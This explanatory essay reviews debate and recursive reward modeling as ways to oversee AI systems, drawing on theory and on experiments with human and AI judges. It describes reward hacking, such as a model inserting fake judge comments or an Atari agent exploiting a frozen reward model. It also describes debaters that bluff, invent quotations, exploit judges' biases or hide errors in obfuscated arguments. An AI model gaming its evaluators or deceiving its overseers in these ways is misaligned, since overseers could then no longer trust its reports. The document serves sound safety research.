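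In the paper's example, Alice correctly says the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass next to a dog. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the surroundings, and the argument narrows until he has no plausible answer about one pixel, which Alice then reveals.

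One pixel is enough mainly because the threat of revealing it discourages Alice from lying. If she lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can expose her by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can assume that she is telling the truth.

Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, and that the honest player usually won. They played informally, did not report the number of games or a win rate, and left formal experiments to future work.

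### Why human judges might fail

The digit experiment involved no people or language, and its judge had no opinions that a liar could exploit. The photograph game involved people and language, but its disputes ended with a pixel that nobody could fake, and its judge had no reason to prefer a cat to a dog. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could accept the result and still doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions.

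Irving and colleagues' most direct worry was that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, her opponent Bob has only one line of argument, and it may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, improving the instructions, or training people to judge. It might also be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably.

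Irving and colleagues also worried about debates that people can't follow. In one example, the debaters disagree about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. They narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others, all about objects the judge has never heard of. A person with basic mathematical training could perhaps check that step without understanding the objects, but a debater might also slip in a step that only looks logical. In a long debate, the judge may be able to keep only the last few statements in mind. An honest admission of ignorance would be acceptable, but Irving and colleagues wrote that successful lies "could be disastrous".

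Training debaters by rewarding them for being convincing sounds a lot like teaching them to deceive. The researchers considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody had a definition of honesty that a program could apply, and the debaters might agree on a consistent set of lies. Training might also cycle between honesty and lying, because once both debaters are honest, they could forget how to spot lies, and then one of them could start lying again and win for a while.

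### What happened with human judges?

Researchers began testing written debates with people in the early 2020s. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues summarize the results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of the language model GPT-4.

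Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. The 2018 paper had recommended giving debaters extra information as a substitute for extra ability while no AI system could reason better than its judge. But a debater who can quote a hidden text gives the judge new evidence, whereas a more capable AI might have the same evidence as the judge and only understand it better. The results for that case are weaker. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters had a hidden text, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) got mixed results without one.

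Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without using hidden texts. They recruited 507 participants for five versions of the experiment and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the topic, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words.

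Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The result for debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

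Results from Carro and colleagues support the 2018 suggestion to use several judges. When they combined individual verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Group discussion made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 63.0% after groups read the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in the combined sample.

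Debaters can also persuade people without better evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using extra length, unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim that might anchor the judge's opinion. The manipulated side was right in some debates and wrong in others. They produced 68 debates, including four without manipulation, and 369 people each judged one.

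The manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues had selected the manipulations for effectiveness, keeping a debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. The result shows that people are vulnerable to such techniques, but not how often debaters would discover them during training.

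Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, that side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so some stories may have been harder than others.

Only 30% of participants could identify the biased side. Those who could were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been better judges to begin with, but another experiment also suggests that evidence helps more than argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its reasoning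 and conclusions, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and quotations. The assistant had no opponent, so the experiment did not test whether a second AI could have corrected this overreliance.

### Can AI systems judge debates?

Under the 2018 plan, AI models would judge most training debates. Carro and colleagues also tested several models as judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

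Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They used code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposed an answer, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. Their post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), lists these three as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and a large Qwen3.5 model with a smaller one. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to accept the criticism instead of checking it. So a judge can be weaker than the debaters, but it apparently has to be good enough to check what they say.

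These experiments used existing models without training them to debate, although training was the purpose of the 2018 proposal. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic worked on training, but changed the game so that the judge evaluated the whole transcript instead of a single disputed point. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) write in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this work did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. They report the first success in doing so, with models that had to argue for a wrong answer half of the time.

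In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of the training idea. They tested whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. A model called Alice solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a copy called Bob criticized the solutions. A smaller, fixed model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

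Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained fake comments attributed to the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more useful result is that accuracy lasted as training continued, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when a model had reached its peak and would have to rely on further training not to make it worse.

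Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticisms. In early experiments, he wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but they also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

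They also tried a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. Bob then bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to Bob made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. This fits the 2018 idea that further rounds help a weak judge, although Alice's replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

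It is less clear how much the critic has to learn. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated several candidate statements and kept the one that did best with the judge, as a less compute-intensive substitute for training. Choosing among ten candidates raised accuracy by 20 to 40%, but improving the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The results might differ because picking the best of ten candidates is a milder form of optimization than training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained players on a newer variant of debate and found that the players settled into strategies that exploited the judging side's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

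Kenton and colleagues ran another experiment directly relevant to the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. They fixed Alice's solutions and rewarded Bob based on the correct answers. Bob learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

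## How did recursive reward modeling recast the idea?

In debate, an opponent helps the judge by looking for mistakes. Leike and his co-authors at DeepMind built on the 2017 work on learning from human preferences and proposed a different kind of help, AI assistants that each check one aspect of a piece of work.

Leike and colleagues address what they call the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave as their user intends. A reward model learns what the user wants, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The agent can therefore find solutions the user would never have thought of.

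Such surprises can be good or bad, and Leike gave an example of each in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. AlphaGo turned a game around with a move that no human would have made. An agent in a boat-racing game never finished the race, because it could score more points by circling in a lagoon where markers kept reappearing. A good reward model has to reward moves like AlphaGo's without rewarding behavior like the boat's.

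### Training the author of a fantasy novel

A user first trains an agent, A1, directly with reward modeling. The user then trains A2 on a harder task, and A1 helps evaluate A2's work. A2 can help evaluate A3, and in general A(k−1) helps the user evaluate A(k).

The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging them without help would take far too long. Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and the user reads 250 words a minute. Comparing two novels takes over 13 hours, so 1,000 comparisons take more than 13,000 hours. With assistants, training could go like this:

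1. The user decides what matters in a novel, such as the plot, the characters, the grammar and the prose.
2. The user trains assistants with reward modeling to summarize the plot and the characters' development, check spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows.
3. The author agent writes novels, and the assistants report on them.
4. The user judges the novels with the help of these reports, and a reward model learns to predict the user's verdicts.
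5. The author agent trains on the predicted rewards and writes new novels for the assistants to examine.

If the user can read the reports on two novels in ten minutes, 1,000 comparisons take about 167 hours.

Each assistant has an easier task than the author because it deals with one aspect of the book and writes much less text. Leike and colleagues note that most educated people could do this work. But the assistants can still be hard to supervise. The user has to know the plot to notice that a summary leaves out an important scene, so the summarizer may need to practise on short stories or have assistants of its own.

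Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he would keep breaking down the evaluation until a person could judge every part directly, then train the agents from the bottom up. He guessed that three to five levels would be enough for many tasks.

The parts also have to cover everything the user cares about. If no assistant checks for originality, the author agent could earn high rewards by lightly disguising an existing novel. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose what to check and another could look for omissions. Slides by Leike (2019) include a checklist covering whether the work is well written and novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. In the interview, he said he expected human experts to write such lists for a long time before agents took over.

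Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them and adjust their salaries accordingly. Other teams help with these evaluations, and each manager's evaluation depends on how their team performs. The user instructs the chief executive, teaches employees their jobs, and shows managers how to evaluate. If everyone is very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve or even evaluate quickly.

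### Is judging easier than doing?

The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues reasoned that most people can learn what others want, and that machine learning handles hard-to-define concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They acknowledged that existing models did poorly in unfamiliar situations, but didn't think this contradicted the assumption. They relied heavily on the assumption because they hoped an accurate reward model would prevent a whole class of problems, including harmful side effects and agents that interfere with their off switch.

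The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, in that it can take less work or fewer insights. For example, a scientist can often review a paper with much less effort than it took to write. If this assumption were false, the assistants' tasks might be as hard as the task they are helping to evaluate.

The paper gives a yes-or-no question as a counterexample to its assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Suppose a user asks whether a program has a security hole, and the agent answers "no". The user can't check this answer without searching the program, which was the agent's task. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

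This works well when the answer is "yes", because the agent can point to the hole. But an explanation for "no" has to account for the whole program, and the user may not notice what it leaves out. Asking for explanations therefore helps only if people can check them, and the debate paper had described tasks so hard that people can't.

Some tasks are difficult to evaluate for other reasons. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, gave the example of an agent that teaches mathematics to children. The agent would take days or months to produce an outcome to evaluate, so training would be very slow even if evaluation were easy. Leike thought the method probably wouldn't suit moral philosophy either. A user can judge whether a book on the subject is original or interesting, but Leike didn't know how to judge whether it changes the reader's values for the better.

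### What changed from amplification?

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. The user divides up only the evaluation of the task, whereas the overseer in the amplification paper divides up the task itself, and the agent can do the task by any method.

For example, an expert might estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark by asking how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. With six million people, two pineapples each and two weeks of storage, the answer is about 460,000. A model that imitates the expert learns to ask these questions and combine the answers. An agent trained with recursive reward modeling could use import records instead, and the user would only have to judge the estimate.

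Leike and colleagues thought that imitating expert reasoning would produce agents that were easier to understand and trust, but that the approach might not be economically competitive, depending on how good the expert's reasoning was. Their method lets users give feedback on how an agent reached its result but doesn't require it. Users may be unable to give this feedback if the agent's reasoning is hard to interpret.

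This freedom gives up a possible safeguard of HCH, which consists only of people thinking and consulting one another. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the corresponding tree for recursive reward modeling, in which each model maximizes a reward learned from a person who consults another model. The overview calls it "a very open question" whether such a tree is aligned. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that people need ways to prevent deceptive or disastrous behaviour in both the reward model and the agent. However, Christiano's own plans also relied partly on rewards.

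Shah found recursive reward modeling "less recursive" than amplification. In amplification, the parts of a question are also questions, whereas summarizing a novel is a different kind of task from writing one. Skill at one level may therefore be less useful at the next. Leike and colleagues suggested, however, that the agents could share parameters or even be copies of the same model.

The method can also closely resemble debate. When Vika (2018) announced the paper on LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, a commenter asked how the method would split up a sum such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. Leike replied that this was an example of imitating expert reasoning. In his own example, one agent proposes a plan and another points out its largest weakness, which helps the user judge the plan. The paper also compares such exchanges to logical formulas. But Leike was mainly interested in agents that act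 in the world, while he saw much of the work at OpenAI and Ought as focused on answering questions.

### A research programme for machine learning

Leike and colleagues wrote that their proposal was "shovel-ready" for experiments. Researchers could take an existing game, hide its score from the agent, and use the score both to simulate a user's feedback and to check what the reward model had learned. The paper lists five challenges and ten approaches to explore, several of which address more than one challenge.

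| Challenge | What can go wrong | Approaches to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Users can't provide enough feedback to teach the reward model | Use existing films and texts; give separate feedback on details and on the whole; give feedback in ordinary language |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations | Estimate the model's uncertainty; choose model designs that generalize better |
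| Reward hacking | The agent earns rewards through a loophole | Keep giving feedback during training; train agents to look for loopholes |
| Unacceptable outcomes | A single mistake does too much harm, as when a cooking robot uses a poisonous ingredient | Give feedback on events before they happen; let the agent predict the results of its actions; block dangerous actions |
| Reward-result gap | The reward model is right, but the agent doesn't learn the behaviour it rewards | Search for failures; estimate uncertainty; choose designs that generalize better |

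For one of these suggestions, Leike and colleagues estimated that the films longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours. If labelling an hour of film takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour, labelling them all would cost about $50 million.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* includes a disclaimer that success isn't guaranteed and that the paper is not a plan for achieving alignment. It aims to identify the research questions that would show whether reward modeling can scale. It leaves aside whose preferences an agent should follow, and considers only one agent with one user.

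Wei Dai thought even this narrow problem was not well defined, because a person's judgment may be reliable only in familiar situations. A powerful agent could change the user's surroundings until that judgment no longer made sense. Leike agreed that this was important but considered it outside the paper's scope. Dai replied that it is hard to say what aligning an agent to a user means without understanding how people's judgment fails. His objection is serious for a method that learns its goal from the user's judgments.

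### Loopholes in Atari games

The paper reports no experiment on the recursive step. Its evidence from Atari games comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which tested ordinary reward modeling on nine games. The agents first copied an expert's recorded play, then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. They did better than pure imitation in seven games and better than humans in two, Pong and Enduro.

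In another experiment, the researchers took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. They found ways to raise the predicted reward while their actual score fell. In Hero, players get points for shooting spiders with a laser. Leike described an agent that stood close to a spider, started shooting and then turned away, so that it missed. The agent kept doing this because the reward model predicted a hit and gave a reward anyway.

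Hero was also one of the games in which the learned reward closely matched the real score over 1,000 steps. Ibarz and colleagues explain that their reward models were less accurate over short periods, which let agents exploit badly timed rewards. A reward model can therefore look accurate on one agent's behaviour and still have loopholes that another agent will find.

Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they stopped updating the reward model. If feedback continues, an evaluator can mark an exploit as bad once the agent starts using it often. This is encouraging, but in most of the experiments the feedback came from a program that knew the real game score. Human feedback worked clearly worse than the program's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human evaluator penalized deaths, although the game's scoring does not, and the agent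 became passive.

A person watching Hero can also see that the spider is still alive. Recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks where people can't easily see such failures, so the assistants would have to notice them. Leike and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether better reward models could prevent such exploits in practice, and called this possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

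### Do errors accumulate?

An assistant's mistakes affect the feedback that trains the next agent, which may later become an assistant itself. Leike and colleagues didn't know whether small errors would grow along this chain, but they suggested limiting them by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for and counteract mistakes.

A group of assistants helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three assistants are each wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Assistants that learn from the same user may well share that user's blind spots.

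The user trains the first agent, A1, directly, and each aligned agent then helps to align its successor. Leike and colleagues thought that if training could keep errors small, one could argue by induction that the whole chain was safe. The argument would show that A1 is aligned and that alignment carries over from each agent to the next. Armstrong's objection to amplification applies here too, because each new agent takes on tasks that the previous one never faced.

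The closest experimental evidence covers a single step of reward modeling, in which no agent helps to train another. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human evaluators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors at similar rates to simulated feedback, performance barely changed in most games but fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. The damage from errors therefore depends on the task.

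In December 2019, Leike said that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage" and that his team hadn't done much work on how errors accumulate. A suitable test was hard to find because the task had to be too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for existing agents to learn. One option was to pretend that no program could recognize checkmate and have an amateur judge chess positions, with an assistant that coloured the squares under threat. He thought this could show how well training works when the evaluator occasionally makes mistakes, but easier experiments could answer the same question without recursion.

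## What do the comparisons with complexity classes show?

The 2018 experiments used tasks that people or simple programs could check, so they couldn't show how much harder a task the three methods might handle. The main argument that they could handle harder tasks came from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program and proved that debate could then solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably contains far harder problems than the judge could solve alone. Their proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge that never makes a mistake, and much of the later theory is about weakening those assumptions.

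### From P to PSPACE

Complexity theorists study how fast the number of steps in a program grows as the question gets longer. A program that takes n² steps on a question of length n needs 10,000 steps when n is 100. A program that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer. The first program runs in polynomial time and the second in exponential time.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is easy.

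Irving and colleagues extended this comparison step by step. Let q be the question and H a judge that runs in polynomial time. A judge who answers alone computes H(q) and can solve only problems in P. If an agent may first offer some evidence x, the answer is "yes" when

∃x H(q, x),

which means "there exists an x for which H accepts". These are the problems in NP. If a second agent can reply with y, the formula becomes

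∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "there exists an x such that H accepts for all y". Suppose a factory manager asks whether any schedule for 1,000 robots keeps production going no matter which ten robots break down. Alice proposes a schedule, Bob names ten robots, and the judge simulates the result. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten robots, but the judge has to examine only the one that Bob picked.

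| Turns | Formula | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-turn games |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | Games with n turns |
| Growing polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The classes with a fixed number of turns make up the polynomial hierarchy, and PSPACE contains all of them. A program for a PSPACE problem may use only a polynomial amount of memory, but it can reuse that memory, so it may run for an exponential number of steps. One PSPACE problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

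Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, but nobody has proved that they differ. If they were equal, a polynomial-time judge could in principle solve every problem in PSPACE without any debaters.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the prime numbers up to some limit. A judge who can test one number at a time would need exponentially many tests alone, but only one in a debate.

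There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her number is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's claims for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
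| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two counts must add up to the total in dispute, so if that total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. If she had said six at the start and counted correctly throughout, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

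Doubling the range adds only one halving. A debate about the primes below 2²⁰⁰ takes 200 halvings, and the judge still tests one number at the end.

Irving and colleagues pointed out that this works perfectly because the parts combine by addition. They weren't sure it would work for questions that require weighing different kinds of evidence, such as where to go on holiday.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

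The paper's theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof has three steps:

1. By a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), with a polynomial-time H and polynomially many turns.
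2. Alice chooses the values after each ∃, Bob chooses those after each ∀, and H judges.
3. If the formula is true, Alice has a first statement that lets her win whatever Bob replies. If it is false, Bob can answer any first statement and win. The winner therefore reveals the answer.

The comparison depends mostly on the textbook theorem, and halving explains why that theorem holds. A program with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ different memory states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must repeat a state and then loop forever. When Alice and Bob disagree about the program's output, Alice states the contents of its memory halfway through the run, and Bob chooses the half he disputes. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

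The mathematics was much older than the debate paper. In 1981 Chandra and colleagues studied alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers that alternate between checking whether some choice works and whether every choice works. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces to that work the idea of all-powerful provers (the theorists' word for debaters) convincing a polynomial-time judge, and credits Feige and Kilian (1997) with another model of competing provers. Irving and colleagues cited only Sipser's textbook for the PSPACE result. Their contribution was to connect the classes to ways of training AI systems, and they wrote that their complexity arguments "are analogies only".

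### Amplification takes more levels

According to Irving and colleagues, amplification also reaches PSPACE, because PSPACE can also be defined as the class of problems solvable by polynomial-depth recursion. The overseer can ask for a program's memory state halfway through a run, then ask where the program ends up from that state. Each subquestion covers half as many steps, as in the permutation puzzle, where 13 moves were split into two sets of six and one extra move.

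The full tree may have exponentially many questions, but a program can work through it one branch at a time, keeping only the current path in memory. A tree of polynomial depth therefore needs only polynomial memory. This argument comes from the debate paper. The amplification paper relied on experiments and on arguments about how people divide work.

The two methods can still need very different depths, as in the earlier example of choosing a holiday destination. Debate needs only two turns in that example because the question has the form "there exists a destination x that is at least as good as every y", and Bob can pick any alternative y in his single move.

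Debate doesn't always have this advantage. To check the average of a million numbers, the debaters have to halve the set about 20 times, as with the primes.

### Can a helpful assistant play "for all"?

In the reward modeling paper, Leike and colleagues apply the same comparison to assistants. Ordinary reward modeling corresponds to ∃x φ(x), where an agent proposes a behaviour x and φ is the user's verdict. One level of recursion changes the formula to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where agent A2 proposes x, agent A1 responds with assistance y, and the user judges x with the help of y.

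This is less natural than in debate, because "for all y" means that x must survive the worst possible reply. Bob looks for that reply because he wants Alice to lose, but an assistant who summarizes a novel has no such aim. If A1 just finds a y that helps the user approve of x, the formula is ∃x ∃y φ(x, y). One agent could supply both x and y, so the second agent would add nothing in complexity terms, and the problem would still be in NP.

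A helpful assistant can play this role if its job is to find counterexamples. Suppose A2 writes a program and the user asks A1 for an attack that breaks it. The user can check any attack A1 finds, and so can reward A1 for finding real ones. A1 doesn't need to have A2's failure as a goal. But if A1 reports that it found nothing, the user has to trust that it searched well enough. The paper's agents that look for omissions in one another's work are assistants of this kind.

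One conclusion Leike and colleagues drew from the analogy was that the common belief that P and NP differ supports their assumption that evaluating is often easier than doing. The support is modest, because even if P and NP differ, and some problems are therefore harder to solve than to check, that doesn't show that writing good novels or designing good policies is among them.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also suggests that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general range of tasks, because mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all"). The complexity comparison doesn't support a claim this broad, because it assumes that the quantified variables x and y have limited length and that the user can check the final result quickly. Mathematical statements often range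 over infinitely many numbers, and no program can decide all such statements, even when they have the same sequence of quantifiers as the ones in the comparison.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues listed two assumptions in their theory that real systems won't meet: that judges have limited ability but make no errors, and that debaters have unlimited computing power.

The first matters a great deal because a liar can steer the debate towards the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but can test every other number correctly. There are 31 primes below 128, but Alice claims there are 32, counting 91 as the extra one. Each time the range is halved, the only false count Bob can find is for the half containing 91, and when they reach 91 the judge sides with Alice. A skilled liar can therefore win the whole debate when the judge is wrong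 about only one number in 128. The paper suggests that above some level of judging ability, the debaters' skill is the only practical limit, but whether people reach that level is a question for experiments.

Irving and colleagues note that, in theory, debate still reaches PSPACE when the judge can look at only a few statements at a time, much as an amateur can check a game of Go move by move without following the strategy. But they suspect that real people would judge worse this way.

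Unlimited computing power is just as important. In the debate about primes below 2²⁰⁰, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts are false. The best method the paper cites for counting the primes exactly would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is impossible in practice. The judge's work is easy only because the debaters are assumed to have done this computation.

Random processes cause another difficulty. Suppose the question is how an epidemic will develop, and infections are equally likely to rise or fall each day. Alice describes a month in which they rise on all 30 days. The chance of this is about one in a billion, but a rise on any particular day is plausible, so Bob can keep halving the month without finding a step he can fault. Fixing the random events in advance would restore the theorem, but Irving and colleagues thought practical systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game,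 and left the problem open.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their study of debate with people at OpenAI between July and December 2019. One of their improvements was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate that doesn't know what has happened since. A debater who changes the meaning of a word halfway through is likely to contradict the copy. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination raises the theoretical limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose evidence may be exponentially long.

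But the work with people also revealed a problem that the higher limit doesn't address. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make an argument with a fatal error that is too hard for either debater to find.

Testing whether a number is prime is a simple example. Alice claims that 8,633 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 92. She can stop at 92 because 93² is larger than 8,633. Her last claim is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. Bob can find this error easily, but not if the number has hundreds of digits. He can still use a fast test to show that such a number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its divisors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Bob then knows that one of Alice's claims is false, but not which one. If she makes 1,000 claims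 and one is false, a random guess exposes her in one debate out of 1,000 on average.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against every long argument in which Bob suspects a hidden error, because Bob could raise the same suspicion about long honest arguments. In their summary in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, Barnes and Christiano said they had no fix and thought the problem might be "an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". Amplification is vulnerable because its overseer also combines answers to many subquestions and may be unable to tell which one is wrong.

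The 2018 theorem is still true, because a Bob with unlimited computing power could always find the divisor. But the problem shows that we can infer little from the theorem about debaters who can't find it.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the rules so that the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. The debaters predict what people would answer, and the judge asks actual people.

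In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her work. Bob either accepts it or points to one mistaken step, and a person checks that step. If Alice drafts a legal contract, for example, people have to judge only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. In this version, the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie becomes a precise mathematical statement, which Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved for their setting.

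The result covers a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE. Alice's work must have polynomial length, and a careful person must be able to check all of it, given enough time. Bob can find any flaw that a careful reading of every step would reveal, because he can do that reading himself. The theorem does not cover arguments that are too long or too strange for anyone to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented this limit as an open problem and said that their model may overestimate how accurately AI systems can predict human judgements.

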